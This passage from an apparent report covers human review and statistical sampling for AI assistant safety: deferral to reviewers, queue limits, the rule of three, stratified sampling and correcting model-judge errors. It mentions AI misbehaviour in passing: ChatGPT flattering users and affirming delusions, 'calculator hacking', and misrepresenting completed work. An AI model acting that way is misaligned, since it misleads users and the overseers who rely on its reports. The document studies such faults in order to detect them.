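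Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. They treat "defer" as one more label that the classifier can choose, and train it on examples that include the expert's decisions. The classifier can then concentrate on cases that the expert handles badly. In one of their examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups. A simple classifier does badly on both groups if it tries to fit both, but it can do well if it learns only the smaller group and defers on the rest. An earlier paper, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), supports this idea with experiments in which, for any given share of cases handed over, a model that had learned to defer was more accurate than one that only rejected uncertain cases.

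Mozannar and Sontag also allow for an expert who has information that the classifier lacks. This matters for AI assistants because a reviewer may see the account's history when the screen was given only one exchange. Such a reviewer can be worth consulting even if the screen's confidence is fairly high.

The method needs records of reviewers' decisions on cases whose correct answers were later established. Such records may be scarce for rare harms, and they go out of date as staff and policies change. A provider could start with a simpler method, for example by estimating reviewers' error rates separately for each language and type of harm.

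### Two tests of handing cases over

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of a language model's content moderation verdicts were wrong. The language model could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second, much simpler model estimated the chance that the verdict was right. It used the probability of each answer, the language model's stated confidence, and whether the language model had chosen one of the inconclusive answers. If the estimated chance was below a threshold, the case went to a person.

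If an answer is inconclusive because evidence is missing, the case can go to a senior reviewer. If the definition is unclear, another reviewer may not be able to decide either, and staff should probably rewrite the policy.

The researchers tested the new method on English texts about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, gave about 900 verdicts. The best simple method, which used only the gap in probability between the model's top two answers, sent 331 of them to people. The new method sent 148, and Bachar and colleagues report that it reduced costs by 71%.

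That reduction is too large because the formula behind it double-counts the benefit of catching an error. It sets the cost of a caught error to zero, then also subtracts what the error would have cost if missed. If the benefit counts only once, the published scores imply a reduction of roughly 44%. They also imply that the new method cost about as much as trusting the model every time.

Human review was barely worth its cost in this test because the team estimated that an error cost only about one and a half times as much as a review. They based that estimate on the business a platform would lose when customers left. Missing a threat of violence would do far more harm, so even many unnecessary reviews could be worthwhile to catch one.

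Results on short videos in 12 languages were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the new method sent 20 verdicts to people instead of 90, but it was worse than the simple method at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. With the three open models, it did not reduce the number of verdicts sent to people. Each video test contained only 45 wrong verdicts, so small differences mean little. Asking a model to reason step by step made it more confident without making its confidence more reliable.

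Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, put a larger model between a small model and a person. In their main test, a model with 1 billion parameters answered first. If its confidence was low, a model with 8 billion parameters answered instead, and if the uncertainty was too high, the question went to a person. The multiple-choice questions came from school science and medical exams. They assumed the person was always right and counted each handover as a tenth of an error.

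On three of the four question sets, the cascade had a lower total cost from errors, computing and handovers than either model alone. On the fourth, which came from US medical board exams, the gain was unclear, probably because the confidence scores were poor. Having the larger model check the small model's answers helped on the science questions, but no method of checking worked reliably on the medical ones. This is discouraging because providers most need reliable confidence scores on difficult cases. Both studies used models that were small or old by late 2026. Newer models make fewer errors, but their confidence scores may not be any better at identifying the errors that remain.

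### What happens when reviewers fall behind

A threshold that works on an average day can fail when reviewers are absent. The 93 reviewers can handle 18,600 cases a day, only 50 more than arrive. If half of them are absent for one day, 9,250 cases pile up, and clearing them at 50 a day takes about six months. A hundred reviewers would clear the same backlog in a week, so a sensible provider would hire more than the minimum of 93.

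A screening system could also send people fewer cases when the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied this for social media, where reviewers are very scarce. In spring 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Under their rule, a post goes to a person if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine is greater than the harm of making other posts wait longer. They estimate the harm of waiting from the number of similar posts already in the queue, so the threshold for human review rises and falls with that number.

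In simulations, this rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller. It also assumes that a harmful post keeps doing damage until someone removes it, whereas an assistant's answer may do most of its damage when the user first reads it. For assistants, a fast queue is most useful when the conversation is ongoing or the same account is likely to try again.

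Lykouris and Weng point out that the machine learns only from the labels people give to the cases it sends them. If it wrongly classifies some type of case as harmless and never sends one for review, it gets no labels that could correct the mistake. They propose reserving one place in the queue, which reviewers take first, for a case whose label would improve future decisions, even if the case wouldn't be worth reviewing for its own sake.

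### What makes a case worth a person's time

An error does more harm when the case is severe or the consequences can't be undone. A provider can restore a blocked answer in seconds, but it can't undo a police visit to the wrong house, so a person should approve irreversible steps even when the software's confidence is high. Severity alone is a weaker reason for review. When an uploaded image matches the hash of a known child abuse image, the harm is very serious, but the match is almost certainly correct and the software can block the file at once.

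Meta ranks cases for its reviewers by severity, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, last updated in 2022, posts that could lead to harm offline, such as those about terrorism or suicide, are among those its reviewers see first. Speed of spread matters less for private chats, where the closest equivalent is the number of users who receive the same bad answer. If every dog owner gets the answer from a model that cocoa mulch is safe, one reviewer who notices the mistake can help all of them, provided someone then corrects the model.

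When there is no time for human judgement, the system can take a provisional step, such as pausing the conversation, and leave a reviewer to decide whether to lift the pause. This works well if the pause does little harm, but badly for someone who urgently needs help.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between ambiguous cases, where the available information doesn't settle the answer, and novel cases, which are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier may fail on either. More training data often won't help with ambiguous cases. A human reviewer won't help either if they can't see the missing fact, such as whether a security engineer has permission to test a network. The provider might do better to ask the user for proof.

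Novel cases, such as the first chats in which ChatGPT affirmed users' delusions, are harder to route because the classifier may rate them as safe with high confidence. Most classifiers learn the boundary between categories, so they don't measure how unusual a new case is. A provider can add a separate check that measures how far each exchange is from the training data and send the most unusual ones to people. Many of these will be harmless, since people often ask AI assistants strange questions.

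Human review also matters for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from accuracy alone towards legitimacy, roughly whether people can accept a decision as properly made. Under this approach, language models handle easy cases quickly and give a human expert reasons to consider in hard cases involving values, culture or unclear intent. Someone who loses an account may want a person to have made the decision, even if a machine would have been right just as often. Chow's rule doesn't account for this preference unless the provider includes it in the cost of an error.

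### Low-stakes and high-stakes errors

Some errors need no individual review, because a company can find them in a sample later and correct the model. In *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

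Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant multiple of

ρ*k*√*T*.

Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. The bound is useful only if ρ*k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Christiano could not prove that neural networks achieve this bound, but thought they would probably come close.

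He was writing about training AI systems in general and left preventing catastrophes as a separate problem. The distinction also helps decide where to put reviewers. A person doesn't need to see each case if sampling and retraining can easily correct an error, but when one error can do lasting damage, correcting it later is too late for the person it harmed.

Some flattery seems low-stakes, such as praise for a mediocre poem. A company can measure flattery in a sample of answers and train the model to be more honest, but waiting for that fix is acceptable only if nearly all the flattering answers users receive in the meantime are trivial. If 1% of 1 billion daily exchanges contain flattery and the fix takes two weeks, users receive 140 million such answers. For a user who is becoming delusional, hundreds of them may add up to serious harm. Christiano acknowledges that many small decisions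 can together cause great damage, especially when people can't understand what is happening.

Retraining also has to reward the right behaviour. Users often like flattery, so training on their ratings may make it more common. Christiano regards finding a good training objective as the main difficulty that remains when stakes are low. Human judgement is valuable for deciding what counts as flattery, and carefully reading a modest number of samples may be enough.

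A wrongful ban falls between the two categories. The provider can restore the account, but a student who loses access the night before a deadline has already been harmed, and better training next month would help other users but not her. The stakes therefore depend on how quickly she can get the ban reversed and on how many users are wrongly banned. If the provider banned every account behind the 18,550 cases without review, and each case came from a different account, about 10,000 harmless users would lose their accounts every day.

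One bad answer to a user in a suicide crisis can contribute to a death, which no later correction can undo. Yet a person can't review every such conversation before the assistant replies. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million users a week express suicidal intent, which is about 170,000 a day even if each does so only once that week. If each reviewer handled 200 cases a day, at 2.4 minutes per case, the work would take about 860 reviewers. The first response has to be automatic, so the company must train and test the assistant carefully in advance. Reviewers can then concentrate on conversations with signs of immediate danger.

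### Where to put the reviewers

People can approve answers before users see them, review flags afterwards, audit past exchanges, or hear appeals. The table shows these four options for the provider with 1 billion daily exchanges. It assumes that an audit covers 10,000 random exchanges a day and that a fifth of the harmless users would appeal if the machine acted alone on all 18,550 cases.

| Placement | Reviewers needed | What a reviewer can still change | What reviewers don't see |
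|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every answer | 5 million | The answer itself | Nothing |
| Approval of answers flagged by both stages | 93 | The answer itself | 1,450 violations |
| Review of the same flags after release | 93 | The account and later answers | 1,450 violations |
| Audit of a random sample | 50 | The model, the screens and the rules | Almost every individual case |
| Appeals only | 10, plus those needed for appeals by violators | The penalty | Missed violations and the mistakes that nobody appeals |

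Human review can prevent a bad answer from reaching the user only if it happens before the answer is released. *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* (Meincke and Terwiesch, 2025) describes a hospital chatbot that works this way. When a patient asks how to prepare for surgery, an operator approves the chatbot's reply before it appears. One operator can oversee several chatbots, though the right number is difficult to determine.

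A hospital has far fewer conversations than a consumer assistant. Holding only the 18,550 twice-flagged answers for approval would be possible, but splitting 93 reviewers across three shifts would put only 31 on duty at a time. They would have almost no spare capacity, so many users would wait much longer than the 2.4 minutes a review takes. More than half of the held answers would be harmless. Approval makes more sense for a few slow and consequential actions, such as sending money, which users can often approve themselves.

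Review after release can use the same number of people without making anyone wait. It suits decisions about accounts, which are less urgent, and lets reviewers see whether the user tried again after a refusal. However, a harmful answer will already have reached the user unless an automatic screen stopped it.

A later audit works best for common, low-stakes faults. The violations in the example are so rare that a daily sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain one about once every ten days. Meincke and Terwiesch suggest both approval and later audits for simple, high-volume tasks, and prefer that a human operator write the response when the risk is high. They base this advice on experience with companies, not on an experiment comparing the placements. A consumer assistant also can't follow it fully, because high-risk questions arrive in the same chat window as all the others and there are too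 many for people to answer.

Relying on appeals alone takes the provider little effort because users choose the cases. In the example, 2,000 harmless users appeal and the other 8,000 stay blocked. Some may not know that they can appeal, and others may switch to another assistant. Appeals also reveal only wrongful blocks, since nobody appeals when a screen misses a violation.

Appeals are still necessary when people review every flag before any penalty. If the 93 reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 10,000 false flags, 500 harmless users a day receive a penalty. A second reviewer can correct some of these mistakes, especially if the user can explain something that wasn't in the conversation.

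## Sampling conversations to measure what screening misses

Reading flags and hearing appeals cannot show how many violations the screen missed. In the example with 1 billion daily exchanges, the screen catches 9,000 violations and misses 1,000. If it missed 100,000 instead, its recall would fall from 90% to about 8%, but reviewers would find the same 9,000 violations among the same million or so flags.

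A second screen may flag violations that the first one missed, and statisticians can estimate the total number of violations from the overlap between the two. But this estimate assumes that the screens fail independently, and OpenAI's checks on prompts and answers apparently did not. When screens tend to miss the same violations, the estimate is too low. To measure violations without relying on any screen, the provider has to sample exchanges at random, including unflagged ones, and check them for violations.

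### From a unit to an interval

Staff first decide what to count. They then draw cases with known probabilities, label each one, weight the labels to correct for any unequal chances of selection, and report the result with an uncertainty interval.

A rate can be measured per exchange, conversation or user, and the choice can change the figure a great deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. The average user sent about 26 messages a week at the time, and a user is counted if even one message shows signs. The user figure would probably be higher for a month than for a week, because each person would have more chances to be counted.

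If harm shows only across several conversations, as in the cases OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes, the provider has to sample users, or at least show the labeller the earlier conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic. The grader could see the conversation up to each message but graded only the model's next answer, so their rates are per answer.

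Social media companies faced the question of what to count before AI assistants became popular. Facebook, which has published prevalence figures since 2018, counts views of posts instead of posts because a post that a million people see can do more harm than a thousand posts that nobody sees. For private chats, counting exchanges comes close to counting views.

Like Chatterji and colleagues, Williams and colleagues excluded some traffic that weighting can't recover. They left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, Temporary Chats, business accounts, and conversations with attached files.

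Ten exchanges from one conversation are also worth less than ten from separate conversations, because they tend to resemble each other. If each sampled conversation contributes *m* exchanges and the correlation between them is ρ, a sample of *n* exchanges is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 conversations of ten exchanges each and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 exchanges are worth about 1,800.

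When violations are common, the usual 95% interval for their rate is the observed rate *p* plus or minus 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of exchanges sampled. The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only a few violations. If 3 of 10,000 exchanges are violations, it gives a range from slightly below zero, which is impossible, to 6.4 in 10,000. An exact calculation gives 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000, or about 60,000 to 880,000 violations a day at 1 billion exchanges a day.

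### The rule of three

Often the sample contains no violations at all. Suppose the true rate is *p*. Each randomly drawn exchange is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

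*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if 10,000 sampled exchanges contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 1 billion exchanges a day, that would be 300,000 violations.

The same equation gives the sample size needed to find something rare. In the running example, about 999 million exchanges are unflagged and 1,000 of them are violations, or about one in a million. The provider would have to sample about 3 million unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. At thirty seconds each, reading them would take 3,000 reviewers a full working day. A provider that read 10,000 a day would need 300 days, during which the screen, the model and users' behaviour would change.

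Finding one violation would also be weak evidence about the total. In a sample of 3 million, each exchange represents about 333 unflagged ones, so the exact confidence interval for a single violation would be about 8 to 1,900 missed violations a day. To estimate the number to within 20%, the provider would need to find about 100 violations, which would take a sample of around 100 million exchanges.

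OpenAI has used the rule for samples far too large for people to read. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had a language model grade answers in roughly 100,000 conversations. They note that a fault with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in such a sample. Williams and colleagues used the same 0.003% rate as their detection threshold when they predicted, before checking, that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour. At 1 billion exchanges a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur almost 30,000 times daily.

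The rule also assumes that whoever labels the sample recognises every violation. If a model judge catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Drawing suspicious exchanges more often

A provider can learn more from the same number of sampled exchanges by using the screen's scores. In stratified sampling, it divides traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 missed violations are in a group of 1 million exchanges that scored just below the threshold. The provider draws 10,000 exchanges from this group and another 10,000 from all those with lower scores.

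| | Just below the threshold | All lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged exchanges | 1 million | 998 million |
| Missed violations | 900 | 100 |
| Exchanges drawn | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 100 | 1 in 99,800 |
| Violations in the sample, on average | 9 | 0.001 |

The provider needs only 20,000 draws here to expect nine violations, compared with about 9 million in a simple random sample of unflagged traffic.

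To turn these finds into an estimate for all unflagged traffic, the provider divides each by its chance of selection. This is the inverse-probability estimator:

estimated total = sum of *y*ᵢ/πᵢ over the sample

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if exchange *i* is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the provider would draw it. A violation drawn with a probability of 1 in 100 counts as 100 violations. Nine such violations give an estimate of 900, with an exact confidence interval of roughly 400 to 1,700.

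The formula also works if each exchange has its own probability of selection. In score-weighted sampling, that probability rises smoothly with the screen's score, so the provider doesn't need to set a cutoff between groups. The provider must record each probability when it draws the sample, because it can't reliably reconstruct the probabilities after the screen has changed.

The 100 violations with low scores are much harder to measure. On about 999 days in 1,000, the sample from that group contains none of them, and the estimated total is around 900. On the remaining day it contains one, which counts as 99,800 violations and raises the estimate to about 100,700. The estimates average out to the correct 1,000 over many days, but a single day's estimate comes close to that only if chance raises the estimate for the other group. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty on an ordinary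 day, when a sample of 10,000 from the 998 million low-scoring exchanges contains no violations. By that rule, the group could contain up to about 300,000.

Stratifying by score therefore gives a good estimate of near misses but very little information about violations that the screen scores as safe. Those violations may be more important, because they include requests from people who have learned to disguise them and kinds of harm that nobody trained the screen to detect.

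The provider should not put nearly all its draws just below the threshold, even though violations are most concentrated there. To estimate the total number of violations with the least error, it should make each exchange's chance of selection proportional to the square root of the probability that the exchange is a violation. Exchanges just below the threshold are about 9,000 times as likely to be violations as the rest, so the provider should draw them only about 95 times as often. Of 20,000 draws, about 1,700 would then come from just below the threshold and 18,300 from the lower scores. This calculation requires the true probabilities, but the provider has only the screen's scores, which are wrong for the violations it most wants to find.

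Strata can also be based on information the screen doesn't use, such as a user complaint, a later account ban or the verdict of a very different model. Stratifying by language is useful too. If 0.1% of traffic is in Yoruba, a simple random sample of 10,000 exchanges contains about ten in Yoruba, too few to show whether the screen works in that language. Drawing 2,000 Yoruba exchanges would give a usable estimate for any fault that affects a few percent of them, and the weights would keep the extra exchanges from distorting the overall rate.

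### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 figures for psychosis, mania and suicidal intent became widely known as numbers of people. According to Platformer, the release also implied that 1.2 million users a week might be forming an unhealthy bond with the chatbot. OpenAI defined the signs of each condition in detailed guides, reviewed the definitions with outside mental health experts, and used an automated system to detect the signs in conversations. The company gave no sample size, sampling design or interval.

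A figure of 0.01% of messages could have been rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, a threefold range. For suicide, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because the definition for messages is broader, dividing one figure by the other doesn't give the number of such messages per affected user.

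False positives may matter more than either problem. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some to detect a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people with apparent signs of psychosis or mania. The figures could also be too low, because people in distress may not mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI called the figures its best current estimates and said they might change materially as its methods improved.

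The release reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from different models and agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. That rate measures agreement about the models' answers, so it can't show whether the prevalence estimates are accurate. OpenAI published no such figure for agreement on which users were showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent.

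OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates, so the 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI reported that the updated model met its standards in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the earlier version. But it had chosen those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the remaining 8% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

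Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported early measurements of bad answers to real users during A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. OpenAI again did not publish the rates, and it warned of wide error bars. The error bars are wide because bad answers are rare. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania and the model answers a tenth of those badly, one message in 100,000 gets a bad answer. OpenAI would then need to label about 4.7 million messages from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had halved this rate.

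Most of the differences had low statistical confidence, but there was high confidence that GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations, the same model did slightly worse than the earlier one. Both results may be right, since the test conversations were typically very long and began with bad behaviour from earlier models, while the A/B test covered whatever users said. The A/B test is a better guide than the difficult conversations to how many people are affected, but a worse one to how the model behaves in the worst conversations.

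OpenAI's May 2026 update on sensitive conversations reported further improvements on difficult tests but no new estimate of how many users show these signs.

### Microsoft's weekly classification

A sample can be so large that chance hardly affects the results. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes the Semantic Telemetry project, in which language models classify hundreds of millions of sampled, anonymised Bing Chat conversations each week by main topic, the user's expertise and whether the user seemed satisfied. The project measures use rather than safety, but a safety team working at this scale would face the same problems.

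With a simple random sample of 100 million conversations, the 95% interval around a rate of 1% is 0.002 percentage points either side. Labelling introduces much larger errors. To save money, Microsoft tried giving the labelling model ten conversations at once. When it repeated the same run, an average of 15 to 20% of the conversations changed category. Cutting long conversations short also saves money, but it could bias safety measurements, because warning signs sometimes appear only late in a conversation.

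A new labelling model can also shift the measured rate even when users' behaviour has not changed. Before adopting one, Microsoft runs it on a small representative sample and compares the results with a known baseline. If they differ, staff adjust the instructions and try again, although Microsoft notes that the new model may be more accurate. A provider that publishes a trend could label the same sample with both models for a while, so that readers can tell how much of any change comes from the switch.

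Unlike screening, measurement doesn't need immediate labels, which can lower its cost. Microsoft found that services that return labels within about a day cost roughly half as much as immediate ones.

### Samples chosen to find problems

A sample that is good for finding faults may be useless for estimating their rate. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns over WhatsApp in India. Each week the team filters the real conversations, removes duplicates and reviews what remains. Reviewers look for missed emergencies, needless alarms, calculation errors and answers that ignore what the user said earlier. They also note recurring patterns and recommend changes.

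Jha and colleagues used this work to discover failures, not to estimate an overall rate of accuracy or safety. Removing duplicates alone would distort such an estimate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 messages contain the same question and get a correct answer, while the other 100 are all different and 10 of them get wrong answers. The true error rate is 1%, but after the team removes duplicates, 10 of the remaining 101 answers are wrong, or about 10%. If the chatbot instead got the common question wrong and all the others right, the true error rate would be 90%, but the rate after removing duplicates would be about 1%.

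Removing duplicates makes sense when the goal is to find faults, because a reviewer learns nothing new from reading the same answer 900 times. The team also changed its review method as it discovered new problems, and clinicians did not confirm the risk labels. These two choices are reasonable for the same goal, but they would make a weekly error rate hard to interpret.

The study's test of emergency detection has a similar limit. The team wrote patient profiles and tested the chatbot on 450 questions based on them, 270 of which described a problem needing immediate or same-day care. The chatbot caught 88.5% of these and raised a false alarm on 13.3% of the rest, so about 91% of its alarms were correct. In real use, most questions are not urgent. If one in 100 were urgent and the error rates stayed the same, only about 6% of alarms would be correct.

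To measure real use, Jha and colleagues instead randomly assigned about 30,000 users to the new chatbot or an older one and averaged over all of them, including the nearly 80% who sent no substantive message. People assigned to the new chatbot sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages per person as those assigned to the older one. Among only those who sent any, the ratio was 1.48. Averages per user include people who never wrote anything, but a weekly review of conversations would miss them.

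### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Under the rule of three, measuring rare failures takes many samples because each sampled exchange shows only whether the assistant failed. But assistants choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal once might get a harmful answer if the user sends it again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce the harmful answer and used these probabilities to predict failures in much larger sets of prompts.

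They call this quantity the elicitation probability. If a model answers the same prompt 1,000 times and gives dangerous instructions twice, the prompt's elicitation probability is about 0.2%. A test that took one answer per prompt would most likely record it as safe. At large scale, most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

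Let *p*ₙ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it often follows a power law:

−log *p*ₙ = *C*/*n*ᵝ

They estimate *C* and β from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities in the test, then use the formula for larger values of *n*. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.01% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log *p*ₙ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when *n* grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the elicitation probability will be about 2% for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 and about 5% for the riskiest in a million.

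The researchers used the forecasts to estimate three things: the success rate of the most dangerous prompt, the share of prompts that succeed more often than a chosen threshold, and the probability of at least one harmful answer. If *p*ᵢ is the elicitation probability of prompt *i* and the model answers each prompt once, the last of these is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

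In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write prompts asking for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. For the most dangerous prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

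These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each. They counted any answer containing a key term as harmful. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right three times in four about whether any prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

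The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as real prompts. Attackers break this assumption when they learn from refusals and change their approach. The ten riskiest test prompts must also be far enough into the tail for the power law to hold, and a small test may contain no example of the kind of prompt that later causes harm. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend further, but forecasting from 10,000 prompts to a billion exchanges in a day would span five orders of magnitude. The method also can't measure harm that lies in the request itself, since asking the model again doesn't change what the user wanted.

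Williams and colleagues tried another way of forecasting at OpenAI in 2026. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. A language model then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. This method needs enough conversations for each fault to appear, so the rule of three still applies. Its advantage is that it uses real prompts and gives an estimate before any user encounters the fault.

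Across three releases, predicted and actual rates usually agreed within a factor of two to five. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some disallowed content changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless web search as if the search tool were a calculator. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the product's tools accurately enough.

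Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, so that researchers outside the company could use the method. The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. They were far worse for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting what work the model had completed. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so there were few chances for such faults to occur.

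## Labelling samples with a model and correcting its errors

In most of these large samples, a language model did the labelling. If 100 reviewers spent thirty seconds on each exchange, they would need a full working day to label 100,000 exchanges, and whole conversations would take much longer. A model judge, a language model that labels or grades exchanges in place of a person, does the same work for very little money. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several judges make about 5,000 decisions on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The most expensive judge in their main test cost about $20, while Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, cost six cents.

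A judge model can also label conversations that no employee reads. Chatterji and colleagues used this method to measure what people use ChatGPT for. Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of a day's views went to content that breaks a given policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

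A larger sample does not correct a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 15 harmless exchanges in every 1,000, it will do so at that rate in a sample of any size.

### Why the raw count runs high

Suppose a judge flags 2.0% of a random sample of 100,000 exchanges. Its recall, or sensitivity, is 90%, and its specificity, the share of harmless exchanges it correctly leaves unflagged, is 98.5%. Although these are good figures, only about 500 of the 2,000 flagged exchanges are violations. The other 1,500 are false alarms. Such a high share of false alarms is usual when violations are rare.

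The judge also misses some violations, which lowers the count, but when violations are rare there are few to miss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the violation rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. For this judge that rate is 13%, so the raw count is too high when violations are less common than that and too low when they are more common.

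Changes in the raw count can also mislead. If violations doubled, the judge would flag 2.5% of exchanges instead of 2.0%, so the raw count would rise by only a quarter. It would rise by the same amount if users behaved as before but the judge's specificity fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect tests in 1978. Let *p* be the true rate of violations, *r* the judge's recall and *s* its specificity. The share of exchanges that the judge flags, *j*, consists of the violations it catches and the harmless exchanges it wrongly flags:

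*j* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*j* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

In the example, this is (0.020 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.900 + 0.985 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.885, or about 0.56%. The raw rate of 2.0% was more than three times this corrected estimate.

The answer depends heavily on the specificity. The table shows what the same 2.0% count implies if the recall stays at 90%.

| Specificity | Implied true rate |
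|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.68% |
| 99.0% | 1.12% |
| 98.5% | 0.56% |
| 98.0% | 0 |
| 97.5% | −0.57% |

At a specificity of 98.0%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. The true rate can't be negative, so a negative estimate like the one in the last row means that chance or a wrong specificity has distorted the calculation. Recall matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.56% to 0.64%.

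A provider has to measure the specificity by having people label some exchanges, and a difference of half a percentage point is hard to detect this way. If people label 1,000 harmless exchanges and the judge gets 98.5% of them right, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 97.7% to 99.3%. The true rate of violations could then be anywhere from zero to 1.4%.

It may be better to use the human labels directly. The provider would need human labels on about 25,000 harmless exchanges to correct this judge well enough to estimate the rate with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.1 percentage points. Without the judge, it could get the same standard error by having people label a simple random sample of about 5,600 exchanges.

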